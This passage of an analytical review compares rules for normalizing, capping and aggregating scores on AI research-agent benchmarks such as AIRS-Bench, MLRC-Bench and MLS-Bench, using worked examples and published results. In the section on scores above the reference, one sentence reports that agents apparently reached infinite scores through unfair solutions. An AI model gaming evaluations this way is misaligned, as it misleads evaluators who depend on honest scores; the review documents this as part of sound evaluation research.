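The formula gives 2 in this example whether the evaluator uses seconds or speedups. It follows from two requirements. A change of units should not affect the score, so the score can depend only on the ratio *s* / *L*. Credit for successive improvements should also add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice the credit of doubling it once. The only continuous functions that meet both requirements are multiples of the logarithm, and dividing by log(*R* / *L*) gives the reference a score of 1.

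The AIRS-Bench rule is the same formula as the log-ratio when a perfect result is zero, as it is for error. The two differ for accuracy, because AIRS-Bench measures the distance from 1 rather than from 0. The log-ratio also works only for metrics with a natural zero. Dong and colleagues recommend a linear rule for metrics without one, and they put Kaggle's metrics in that group.

### Rescaling gives tasks different weights

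All these rules give a better result on a task a higher score, but they change how much each task counts in an average. Under the linear rule, one percentage point of accuracy (0.01) adds 0.01 / (*R* − *L*) to the score. That is 0.025 on a task whose fixed points are 0.40 apart and 0.5 on a task where they are 0.02 apart, twenty times as much.

In the following invented example, the wide task has fixed points at 0.50 and 0.90, and the narrow task at 0.88 and 0.90.

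| | Wide task, accuracy | Narrow task, accuracy | Wide task, score | Narrow task, score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.800 | 0.885 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.700 | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Agent B leads because one point of accuracy on the narrow task counts for more than ten points on the wide one. This weighting may be right if the last two points on the narrow task took researchers years of work. But normalizing also magnifies noise by the same factor. If accuracy on the narrow task varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the normalized score has a standard deviation of 0.25, as large as Agent A's lead on the wide task.

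Dong and colleagues found extreme cases in suites that test code optimization rather than AI research. One task in SWE-fficiency, where agents speed up existing software, has an expert solution only 1.001 times as fast as the original code. Without a limit on scores, that task would supply a third of the total score across all 498 tasks. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests with open-ended optimization problems, and raw scores on one of them span four orders of magnitude. 5% of the tasks supply 79% of the total score under the linear rule and 11% under the log-ratio.

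Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, use a rule with nearly the opposite weighting. Their suite has 18 machine learning research tasks, and each score is the agent's improvement over the baseline divided by the full theoretical range of the metric:

- max(0, (*s* − *L*) / |best possible − worst possible|)

Accuracy has a range of 1, so a point of accuracy counts the same on every task. In the invented example, with the lower points as baselines, A would lead with an average of 0.153 to B's 0.108. However, an agent that matched the best human result on the narrow task would score only 0.02 on it, so that task would hardly affect the average.

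Zou and colleagues also report how often each agent beats the others on a task. Rescaling the scores can't change this win rate because it depends only on their order, and the same is true of Elo ratings. Average improvement and win rate rank the same two agents first and second. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of experiments, has an average improvement of 0.193 and wins 58.5% of comparisons. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the result, has an average improvement of 0.192 and wins 57.4%.

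### Failed runs and results below the lower point

A scoring rule also has to give a number to runs that produce nothing usable. In AIRS-Bench a failed run scores 0, the same as the worst valid run. An agent therefore can't lower its score by submitting a poor solution instead of none, but it gains almost nothing. Slightly less than half of all runs produced no valid submission, so the choice to score failures as 0 affects a large share of the data.

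*NatureBench* (2026), a suite in which coding agents try to match published results from Nature-family journals, penalizes failure more heavily. An agent's score on each task is its relative gap to the published result, so a match scores 0, and a missing submission scores −1. An agent that matches the published result on nine tasks and submits nothing on the tenth averages −0.10. It ranks below an agent that scores −0.05 on all ten tasks, although the second agent never matches a published result.

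Under a plain linear rule, a valid but harmful solution can cost even more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored −94.7 on MLRC-Bench's unlearning task, which put it last on average. Zou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both raise negative scores to 0. Applying that rule to the published MLRC-Bench scores gives this result:

| Agent | Published average | Average with negative scores set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
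| Gemini-exp-1206 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o with AI ideas | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| o3-mini | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o with human ideas | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | −5.2 | 9.0 |

Claude moves from last to second, as it did when the unlearning task was removed. The argument for a floor is that someone who can compare a new method with the baseline would keep the baseline when the new method is worse, so the loss would not occur in practice. The argument against it is that an agent submitted a harmful method without noticing, and a measure of research ability should arguably count that failure.

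### A lower point that moves

The worst observed run can change when new agents join a benchmark, while the score of a starter program or a human baseline stays the same. In this example, two tasks use the AIRS-Bench rule, and both have a reference score of 0.90 and a perfect score of 1.0. The worst run so far scored 0.70 on task 1 and 0.50 on task 2. Agent A scores 0.85 on task 1 and 0.72 on task 2, and agent B scores 0.80 on both.

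A third agent, C, then joins. Its score of 0.55 on task 2 changes nothing there, but its score of only 0.10 on task 1 becomes that task's new lower point.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A before C joins | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Agent B before C joins | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Agent A after C joins | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Agent B after C joins | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

B overtook A when C was added, although neither A's nor B's results had changed. C's poor result widened the scale on task 1, which halved A's advantage there from 0.26 to 0.13. A's and B's averages also rose, so a reader comparing the two reports might conclude that both had improved.

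When the metric is an error with no upper limit, one very bad run shrinks the gap between other agents' scores more under the linear rule than under AIRS-Bench's. Suppose the published error is 1, the worst run's error is 10, and two agents have errors of 2 and 5. Their linear scores are 0.89 and 0.56, and their AIRS-Bench scores are 0.70 and 0.30. If a new run has an error of 100, the linear scores become 0.99 and 0.96, and the task barely distinguishes the agents. The AIRS-Bench scores become 0.85 and 0.65, so the gap between them halves.

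The problem can affect comparisons between papers. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for choosing which experiments an agent should run. It uses the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks and the same formula, with the worst score across all agents as the lower point. Average scores range from 0.684 without the method to 0.729 with its best version, compared with 0.402 for the best agent in the original AIRS-Bench paper. Much of the rise from 0.402 probably comes from a newer model and a changed procedure for evaluating candidate solutions. But the size of the rise is meaningful only if both papers used the same worst score for each task.

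Evaluators can avoid a moving lower point by fixing it once. *InnoGym* (2025), a suite of 18 tasks that measure innovation, includes three optimization contests that originally ranked entrants against each other. It uses the best and worst scores from each public leaderboard as constants in a logarithmic formula, so a new entry cannot change anyone else's score. Scores based on an agent's percentile among other agents can also shift when the set of agents changes. On ALE-Bench, Dong and colleagues found that adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs in a percentile ranking.

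The reference must also stay the same. In the worked example, if a new paper raised the best published accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, the agent's AIRS-Bench score would fall from 0.57 to 0.40. Foster and colleagues keep using the published results that were current when AIRS-Bench came out.

### AIRS-Bench under its log rule and a linear rule

Lupidi and colleagues also scored their 14 agents with the linear rule, using the same runs and fixed points. They report averages by scaffold for four groups of five tasks each, ordered from easiest to hardest. Averaging the four groups gives the following scores for the full suite.

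| Scaffold | Log rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (6 agents) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| ReAct (2 agents) | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| One-Shot (6 agents) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| All 14 agents | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The order of the three scaffolds is the same under both rules, but the gaps differ. ReAct agents get 74% of the Greedy agents' score under the log rule and 92% under the linear rule. Tree search therefore looks much better than a single line of reasoning under the log rule, but only slightly better under the linear rule. One likely reason is that the linear rule gives more credit for moderately good solutions, and ReAct agents submitted valid solutions more often than Greedy agents on average. The comparison is also uneven because Lupidi and colleagues ran ReAct with only two of the six models. They do not report a linear average for each agent, so it is unclear whether the top agent would keep its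 0.002 lead under the linear rule.

The two rules also rank the tasks' difficulty differently. Lupidi and colleagues list all 20 tasks by average score under each rule, and the Spearman correlation calculated from the two rankings is 0.80. Under the linear rule, the five easiest tasks are the suite's five molecule tasks. Under the log rule, the two easiest are the tasks built on the SICK sentence pairs, and only two molecule tasks are among the five easiest. The task whose rank changes most is forecasting web traffic, which ranks 16th under the log rule with an average score of 0.07 and 9th under the linear rule with 0.37. The four hardest tasks are the same under both rules, with averages of 0.05 or less.

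Lupidi and colleagues sorted their original pool of about 100 tasks into four difficulty bands by average normalized score, then drew a set number from each band to build a suite of 20. A different normalization rule could have put some tasks in other bands and changed which ones were chosen.

Neither rule is clearly correct. Lupidi and colleagues assume that each further reduction in error takes about as much effort as the last, and the logarithm makes sense when that is true. They describe the linear rule as simple and interpretable, but less meaningful when the gap to a perfect score is very small. AIRS-Bench has no independent standard against which to compare the rules. Outside AI research, Dong and colleagues could use the human rating system that comes with ALE-Bench's contests. For the 95 newest models, Kendall's tau between the benchmark ranking and the contest rating was 0.87 under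 the linear rule and 0.92 under the log-ratio.

### Scores above the reference

An uncapped score lets one excellent result make up for many poor ones. In the invented suite of seven tasks, agent A led B by 0.70 to 0.60 because it scored 2.5 on one task. If the evaluator caps every score at 1, A's average falls to 0.49 and B leads. Both averages are correct, but the capped one shows how consistently an agent reaches the human level, while the uncapped one also rewards going far beyond it.

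AIRS-Bench does not cap scores, and its log rule magnifies differences near a perfect score. At first this mattered little, because only 1.58% of the combinations of agent and task beat the published result. Newer agents exceed published results by more. Foster and colleagues report a run with 94.1% accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where the AIRS-Bench reference is 85%. If the lower point were 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two options, that run would score 1.26 under the linear rule and 1.78 under the log rule. If an agent did this in every run, the part of its log score above 1 would add 0.039 to its 20-task average. The best version of Foster and colleagues' method raised the average by 0.045 in total. The agent may also have beaten the WinoGrande reference without the method, so the part above 1 could account for much less of that gain.

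The main argument for a cap is that scores far above 1 often reflect the reference more than the agent. The reference may be weak, or the fixed points may be very close together. The agent may also have found an unfair solution, as the paper on AIRA_2 concluded about most of its infinite scores. A cap limits the influence of all three without the evaluator having to find each case.

The argument against a cap is that it discards the differences between agents that pass the reference. Dong and colleagues tested this with published runs from 145 models on ALE-Bench, where 47.8% of runs beat the median human contestant. They sorted the top ten models into tiers whose members were statistically indistinguishable. The official contest score gave three tiers. When they gave partial credit up to the median human and no extra credit beyond it, all ten models fell into one tier. A score that could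 rise above the human result restored all three tiers.

The benefit of giving credit above the reference disappeared where few runs beat it or where the metrics were erratic. On 74 tasks from MLE-bench, the suite closest to AI research in the study by Dong and colleagues, 10.8% of runs beat the gold-medal threshold. Counting medals separated the top ten of 27 models into four tiers, while scores that gave credit above the threshold separated them into three. Dong and colleagues attribute this to noise from extreme values in Kaggle's metrics.

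Dong and colleagues recommend a compromise, with a floor at the baseline and an upper limit of 3, meaning three times the distance from the baseline to the reference. One task can then add at most 3/*n* to an average over *n* tasks. That is 0.15 for a suite of 20 tasks but 0.43 for a suite of seven, so a single task can still strongly affect the average in the smallest suites. The choice of 3 is a convention, and it mattered little on ALE-Bench, where the limit applied to 4% of runs. The ranking there agreed with human contest ratings about equally well with any limit from 2 upwards, or with none. If many runs reach the limit, Dong and colleagues advise replacing the reference rather than adjusting the limit.

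MLS-Bench's formulas limit every score to at most 1, twice the score of the best human baseline, so no single task can dominate the average. But scores level off as they approach 1, so large improvements earn little extra credit. On the S-shaped curve, an agent that improves on the worst baseline by five times as much as the best human method scores 0.992, and one that improves by ten times as much scores 0.99997. An evaluator would have to look at the raw results to tell small advances from very large ones.

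## Does the way task scores are combined change who comes first?

Different rules for combining agents' rescaled task scores into a ranking can produce different winners. In the invented suite of seven tasks, agent B beat agent A on six, but A scored 2.5 on the seventh, on a scale where 1 is the human result.

| Rule | Question it answers | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | What does the agent score on average? | 0.70 | 0.60 |
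| Mean with scores capped at 1 | How close does it come to the human level across tasks? | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Median | What does it score on a middling task? | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Interquartile mean | What does it score on average, leaving out its best and worst results? | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | By what factor do agents differ on a typical task? | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | Where does it usually place among these agents? | 1.86 | 1.14 |
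| Elo rating | How often does it beat these agents? | 844 | 1156 |

Only the mean puts A first. All the other rules limit the credit that A gets for task 7.

### Averaging the scores

A single task can change the mean by any amount. If A had scored 25 on task 7 instead of 2.5, its mean would be 3.91. The mean is a good choice when the total matters, for example when one large research advance is worth more than six small ones.

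*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compares reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, on 55 Atari video games. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Two of the algorithms score above 50 on the game James Bond, which alone adds more than 0.9 to each one's mean score, about as much as playing every game at human level would.

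The median is barely affected by such results. Changing one task's score can move the median only as far as the next score above or below it, so B's median would stay between 0.5 and 0.7 whatever B scored on any one task. But the median is also barely affected by a few failures. An agent that scored 0 on three tasks and 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 on the others would have the same median as B, 0.6.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise. The evaluator pools an agent's runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. One extreme run then has little effect, but widespread failure still lowers the result. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median between repeated experiments. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. With the median, reliably detecting a 25% improvement took about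 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The interquartile mean needed far fewer. These tests all used the same games, so they show that the interquartile mean reduces noise between runs, but not that it would give the same ranking on other games.

The interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of scores, suits AI research suites less well if agents often fail. In AIRS-Bench, failed runs score 0, and four of the 14 agents produced a valid submission in fewer than a quarter of their runs. Their interquartile means would all be 0, although their ordinary means range from 0.018 to 0.077. Runs that beat the published human result were also rare, so the interquartile mean would almost always discard them, even though they show whether an agent can ever surpass human researchers.

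The geometric mean depends on ratios. Doubling any one of seven scores multiplies it by 2^(1/7), or about 1.10, whether the score was 0.1 or 1. A would need 8.2 on task 7, rather than 2.5, to catch B. Low scores affect the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. If A scored 0.01 on task 1 instead of 0.2, its arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.70 to 0.67, but its geometric mean would fall from 0.49 to 0.32. A single 0 makes the whole result 0, as in MLS-Bench's task scores, and the geometric mean doesn't work with negative scores.

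### Showing the whole distribution

A performance profile is a curve that gives the share of an agent's results above each possible score. It avoids choosing a single average.

| Share of tasks with a score above | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 86% | 43% | 14% | 14% |
| Agent B | 100% | 86% | 43% | 0% |

B's curve is higher up to a score of 0.8, and A's is higher from there to 2.5. The curves show that B is more consistent and that A had one exceptional result. Changing one task's score moves the curve by at most 1/7 at any point. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, changing one run's score moves it by at most 1 / (*M* × *N*).

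If one agent's curve is never below another's, every average in the previous section scores it at least as high. Agarwal and colleagues find that curves often cross in suites with many tasks, and the order of the algorithms on the 55 Atari games does change with the choice of average. A profile therefore does not always rank the agents, but it lets readers see when the ranking depends on the choice of average.

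### Ranks and ratings depend on the other agents

Like a win rate, average rank uses only the order of the agents on each task, so no extreme score can dominate it. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a main result for its machine learning agent. On 21 competitions from MLE-bench, MLZero's average rank was 1.43, compared with 2.36, 2.93 and 3.29 for three other agents. With four agents, the ranks on each task always add up to 10, so these figures show only how the four compare with each other and would not change if all four improved equally.

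Adding an agent can also reverse the order of agents already in the table. In this invented example, A and B attempt five tasks, and C joins later.

| | Tasks 1 to 3 (each) | Tasks 4 and 5 (each) | Mean | Average rank before C | Average rank after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Agent C | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.24 | | 2.6 |

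A still beats B on three of the five tasks. On the other two, C finishes between them and pushes A down to third. B now has the better average rank, although neither agent's scores have changed. Their mean scores also stay the same as long as the rescaling does not depend on C.

Adding an agent can also reverse the order of Elo ratings, which evaluators often calculate with the Bradley–Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does. A gap of *g* points between two agents means that the higher-rated one should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400)). In the example, A leads B by 70 points before C joins, and B leads A by 53 points afterwards. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings are fitted so that each agent's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. When every agent attempts every task, Elo therefore ranks agents by total wins, which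 gives the same order as average rank, but it also predicts how often one agent will beat another.

Including several versions of one agent can distort the win rates that Elo predicts. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. When the data include ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because the many close matches against B have the most influence on the fitted ratings.

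MLRC-Bench, an AI research suite, shows how much these choices can matter. Three of its seven agents are versions of GPT-4o. The medians and average ranks below are calculated from the benchmark's published scores, with each agent's position in brackets.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 9.3 (1) | 5.0 (1) | 3.21 (2) |
| GPT-4o with AI ideas | 7.1 (2) | 0.4 (6) | 4.29 (6) |
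| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3 (3) | 0.5 (5) | 4.21 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 (4) | 0.6 (4) | 3.86 (3) |
| o3-mini | 4.2 (5) | 0.3 (7) | 5.21 (7) |
| GPT-4o with human ideas | 3.5 (6) | 2.2 (3) | 4.07 (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | −5.2 (7) | 3.0 (2) | 3.14 (1) |

Claude comes last by the mean, second by the median and first by average rank. Its very low score on the unlearning task reduces its mean by 13.5 points but counts as only one last place in its average rank. Claude's lead in average rank also depends on which other agents are included. Claude and Gemini each beat the other on three tasks and tied on one. Removing GPT-4o with human ideas puts Gemini ahead, with an average rank of 2.79 to Claude's 2.93.

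One way to avoid this dependence is to compare agents in pairs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the probability of improvement, the chance that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen task. It does not change when a third agent joins, but it treats a 1% improvement on every task the same as a 100% improvement. Another way is to rank each agent against a fixed group of people. *Towards Adaptive ML Benchmarks* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's percentile on each competition's human leaderboard, which other agents can't affect.

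### Three rankings of the same AIRS-Bench runs

Lupidi and colleagues report three results for each of their 14 agents: the average normalized score, an Elo rating and the share of runs with a valid submission. A different agent ranks first on each. The table shows the six agents with the highest average scores.

| Model and scaffold | Average normalized score | Elo rating | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
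| gpt-oss-120b, Greedy | 0.402 (1) | 1122 (2) | 80.0% (4) |
| gpt-oss-20b, Greedy | 0.400 (2) | 1116 (3) | 84.0% (3) |
| o3-mini, Greedy | 0.391 (3) | 1146 (1) | 85.6% (2) |
| GPT-4o, Greedy | 0.309 (4) | 1052 (5) | 78.1% (6) |
| CWM, ReAct | 0.302 (5) | 1076 (4) | 91.0% (1) |
| CWM, Greedy | 0.287 (6) | 1036 (6) | 73.5% (7) |

The average score and the Elo rating order 85 of the 91 pairs of agents the same way (Kendall's tau of 0.87), but gpt-oss-120b has the highest average and o3-mini has the highest Elo rating. For Elo, Lupidi and colleagues treat each comparison of two agents' scores on a task as a game, with a tie if the scores are equal or both agents fail, so the size of a win doesn't matter. A larger win does raise the average more, and gpt-oss-120b had the best results on both SICK tasks. A few large wins like these may explain why it leads on average while o3-mini wins more often.

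The gaps between the top three agents are too small to settle which is best. An Elo lead of 24 points means that o3-mini should beat gpt-oss-120b in 53% of comparisons, but if two equal agents met once on each of 20 tasks, the standard error of their win rate would be about 11 percentage points. The lead of 0.011 in average score would be twice its standard error only if the gap between the two agents had a standard deviation below 0.025 across tasks, and Lupidi and colleagues report high variability between agents on the easier tasks. The 95% intervals they draw around the averages and Elo ratings are more informative than the order of the top three.

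Lupidi and colleagues also enter the published human results as a fifteenth player, with a rating of 1674. That is 528 points above o3-mini, which implies that the human result would win about 95% of comparisons between the two. The ratings always average 1000, so adding an agent 300 points below that average would raise every other rating by about 19 points, even if nothing else changed. Ratings from papers that use different opponents therefore can't be compared.

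### Near-duplicate tasks and crowded fields

An equal-weight average gives more influence to fields with more tasks. Five of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks are about molecules, and four of those use the same data set, QM9. Only one task is about mathematics. If an agent improves by 0.1 on all four QM9 tasks, its average rises by 0.02, ten times the leader's margin over the runner-up. The same improvement on the mathematics task raises the average by 0.005. Elo has the same problem, because it counts a win on each QM9 task separately.

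Evaluators can instead give equal weight to each data set or each field. The next table shows how this changes the average score of all 14 AIRS-Bench agents, calculated from the published averages for each task.

| Equal weight for each | Log rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task (20) | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Data set (16) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Field (7) | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The averages fall because agents did relatively well on molecules and on the SICK sentence pairs. Lupidi and colleagues show individual agents' scores on each task only in a chart, so the effect on the ranking is unclear.

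Jia and colleagues build field weights into the main score of their suite, TAM-Bench, which consists of machine learning competitions. They group tasks by type of data, such as text, images or audio. With *f* for the number of tasks of the same type, each task gets a weight of 1/*f*, and the score is

- sum of (percentile / *f*) / sum of (1 / *f*)

Each type then counts equally, however many tasks it has. The published experiments do not show what difference this makes, because they use an 18-task version with three tasks of each type, so all the weights are equal.

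Weighting by field also has drawbacks. In AIRS-Bench, the single mathematics task would supply 14.3% of the score, and each molecule task only 2.9%. If all task scores varied independently and by the same amount, the weighted score would be as uncertain as a plain average over about 16 tasks. The weighted score also depends on how the curators define a field. AIRS-Bench has three text fields, which together would get 43% of the weight, but they would get only 20% if the curators had counted them as one field.

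Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which finds task weights automatically. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses agents to get high scores and the other chooses tasks to get low scores. Each player can mix several choices in any proportions. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its own mixture. The task player's proportions then become the weights for averaging each agent's scores. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most even one.

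Suppose agent A scores 0.8 on task 1 and 0.2 on task 2, and agent B scores 0.3 and 0.5. A leads by 0.50 to 0.40 on a plain average. Adding an exact copy of task 2 puts B ahead by 0.43 to 0.40. On the original two tasks, Nash averaging gives task 1 a weight of 0.375 and task 2 a weight of 0.625, so both agents score 0.425. With the copy added, the two versions of task 2 share the 0.625 weight, and both agents still score 0.425.

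Nash averaging can also discard most of the data. In the invented suite of seven tasks, it puts all the weight on task 4, where B gets its lowest score, and B wins by 0.4 to 0.3. Lanctot and colleagues criticize the method for discarding data and for its sensitivity to which agents are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the agents, takes control away from the evaluator, and can change its weights abruptly after a small change in scores. Its guarantee also covers only exact copies, so it doesn't apply to the four QM9 tasks, which involve different properties of the same molecules.

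When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, human players tied with the best algorithms. They suggest that AI systems had looked better than humans because the suite had too many games that suited the algorithms. But Nash averaging gives every agent in its equilibrium mixture the same score, so the tie does not show that humans and the best algorithms are equally good at a typical game.

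Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and they recommend a voting rule called maximal lotteries. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes this rule as an older idea that Nash averaging rediscovered. Like Nash averaging, maximal lotteries finds the equilibrium of a game, but each score in the game is the number of tasks on which one agent beats another minus the number on which it loses. An agent that beats every other agent on a majority of tasks always wins, so A would stay ahead of B in the five-task example after C joined. Copies of an agent do not affect the result, but copies of a task do because each one counts as another vote. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because a rule that ignored copies of tasks would prevent the evaluator from giving important tasks more weight.

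## How do the field and the kind of work chosen shift the comparison?

Weighting can correct for a field with too many tasks, but not for a field with none. Curators decide which fields to include in a suite before any agent runs, often through practical requirements such as public data and short running times. These requirements favour some kinds of research, and the agents that do best at those may not do best at others.

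### From a pool of tasks to a suite

Lupidi and colleagues built AIRS-Bench from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collected the best published results on machine learning data sets. They kept data sets that could be downloaded, had separate training and test data, and had a best result published between 2020 and 2025. They then wrote each task by hand, checked the published result against its paper, and replaced it if they found a better one. This produced about 100 tasks from about 85 papers and data sets.

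In the second stage, they cut the pool to 20 tasks. They wanted the smaller list to match the pool in its mix of fields, in the order of the agents and in each agent's average score. Their main measure was the mean absolute error. With *F* for an agent's average score on the full pool and *S* for its average on the subset, this is

- (sum of |*F* − *S*| over all agents) / (number of agents)

Lupidi and colleagues tried four ways of splitting the 20 tasks among the pool's four difficulty bands, which held about 25 tasks each. For each split, they searched for the best subset in three ways: drawing 10,000 random subsets, repeatedly swapping tasks in and out of one subset, and combining good subsets to produce better ones. The best subset had 4 easy, 7 medium, 5 hard and 4 expert tasks, with an error of 0.004. They report that it ranks the agents in the same order as the full pool and that average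 scores on the two never differ by more than 0.02.

This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the subset was checked on the same agents used to choose it. With 25 tasks in each band, about 4 × 10¹⁸ subsets have the chosen mix of difficulty, and the search only had to match the averages of 14 agents. It could succeed by balancing the strengths of those 14, and the subset might then misjudge a new agent. An error of 0.004 is also twice the gap between the top two agents, so a match this close does not by itself guarantee that the same agent ranks first.

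### What the requirements exclude

The 20 tasks can at best represent the pool, which contains only research that met the first-stage requirements. The next table lists requirements from three suites. The right-hand column is inferred from each requirement, not taken from the suites' papers.

| Suite | Requirement | Research that cannot easily qualify |
|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | A published best result on a leaderboard | New problems, and work without a numerical score, such as explaining a model's behaviour |
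| AIRS-Bench | A fixed data set with training and test data | Reinforcement learning through interaction, and collecting new data |
| AIRS-Bench | 24 hours on one GPU | Training large models from scratch |
| MLS-Bench | At least three strong human methods that reproduce inside the code the agent may edit | Questions without good existing methods, and ideas that change several parts of a system at once |
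| MLS-Bench | Smaller experiments must rank known methods as the published ones do | Effects that appear only at large scale |
| CORE-Bench | Code that someone has already verified to run | Papers with missing or broken code |

CORE-Bench's tasks involve rerunning the code of published papers. The papers come from Code Ocean, a website that hosts runnable research code, so an agent gets no credit for being good at rebuilding lost code.

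In MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues shrink experiments only as much as needed to make them practical to run. For example, the language model pretraining tasks use models of 345 million parameters, far smaller than commercial models. Checking that known methods rank in the same order as in published results protects against misleading small experiments, but it covers only those methods, and a new one could still behave differently at full size.

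Some tasks meet every requirement but compare agents with a human result obtained with different resources. The only mathematics task in AIRS-Bench uses SVAMP, a collection of short word problems. The best published accuracy, 94.2%, came from GPT-4 with a special prompting method. The agents had one GPU, and the newest model that Lupidi and colleagues had stored for them dated from 2021, although they could download others. Their average normalized score on the task was 0.01, which may reflect the models available to them more than their ability to do research on mathematical reasoning.

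### Which fields the suites cover

The suites spread their tasks across fields very differently. The table adds AutoLab, a suite of long research and engineering tasks, and uses an updated version of CORE-Bench.

| Suite | Tasks | Largest field | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | Language modeling (6) | 86% |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | Molecules and proteins (5) | 25% |
| AutoLab | 36 | System optimization (15) | 42% |
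| CORE-Bench v1.1 | 39 | Medical science (16) | 41% |
| MLS-Bench | 140 | Language models (18) | 13% |

The RE-Bench count comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other counts use each suite's own categories. If the three text fields in AIRS-Bench were counted as one, they would be its largest subject, with 9 of the 20 tasks.

MLS-Bench covers machine learning most widely, with 8 to 18 tasks in each of 12 areas. AIRS-Bench has no tasks in six of those areas, which supply 67 of MLS-Bench's 140 tasks. The six are robotics, vision, reinforcement learning, optimization, efficient systems and trustworthy learning (topics such as privacy and resistance to attacks). AIRS-Bench's requirements explain why it has no reinforcement learning tasks, but not why it has no vision tasks, since vision has many public leaderboards with downloadable data.

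### Does the order of models change between fields?

Lyu and colleagues report the average score of five models in each area of MLS-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 leads overall with 36.0, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9, GPT-5.4 with 27.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 26.3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus with 23.2. The next table shows the leader in each area and the score of the best human method on the same scale. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives Kendall's tau between the models' order in that area and their overall order.

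| Area | Tasks | Leading model | Its score | Best human method | Tau with overall order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 18 | Gemini | 43.8 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Classical and adaptive learning | 14 | Claude | 36.6 | 41.3 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 | Claude | 28.2 | 35.2 | 0.5 |
| Optimization and theory | 13 | Claude | 50.1 | 41.3 | 0.6 |
| Robotics | 12 | Claude | 45.6 | 41.7 | 0.8 |
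| Vision and generation | 11 | Gemini | 34.4 | 41.3 | 0.4 |
| Deep learning | 11 | Gemini | 44.8 | 41.3 | 0.6 |
| Efficient systems | 10 | Claude | 41.9 | 45.6 | 0.8 |
| AI for science | 10 | Gemini | 34.4 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
| Time series | 10 | Gemini | 34.7 | 42.8 | 0.6 |
| Structured and causal reasoning | 10 | Claude | 39.9 | 47.6 | 0.4 |
| Trustworthy learning | 8 | GPT-5.4 | 39.4 | 45.6 | 0.0 |

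In every research area, the five models rank in a different order than they do on the full suite. In language-model research, Claude comes fourth, behind Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator who tested only language-model research, which makes up most of RE-Bench, could therefore get a very different ranking.

Claude's overall lead of 1.2 points depends on robotics and on structured and causal reasoning, where it beats Gemini by about 14 points in each. Without those two areas, Gemini would lead by 1.3 points. Gemini also leads in language models, AI for science and time series, the areas closest to the subjects of AIRS-Bench. It averages 37.6 across those three, against 31.0 for Claude.

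The comparison with humans also varies by area. The leading model scores above the best human method in 4 of the 12 areas, though its lead in language models is only 0.1 points. In optimization and theory, three of the five models beat the best human method. In reinforcement learning, the best model scores 7 points below it.

These differences between areas may partly be noise. The 12 gaps between Claude and Gemini have a standard deviation of 8.3 points. An area averages about 11 tasks, so chance alone would produce this spread if the gap on a single task had a standard deviation of about 28 points. That is plausible on a 100-point scale where failure in one setting reduces the whole task score to zero. The table is good evidence that the choice of fields can change which model leads when two models are this close, but weak evidence that either model specializes in a particular field.

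### Four families of tasks in AutoLab

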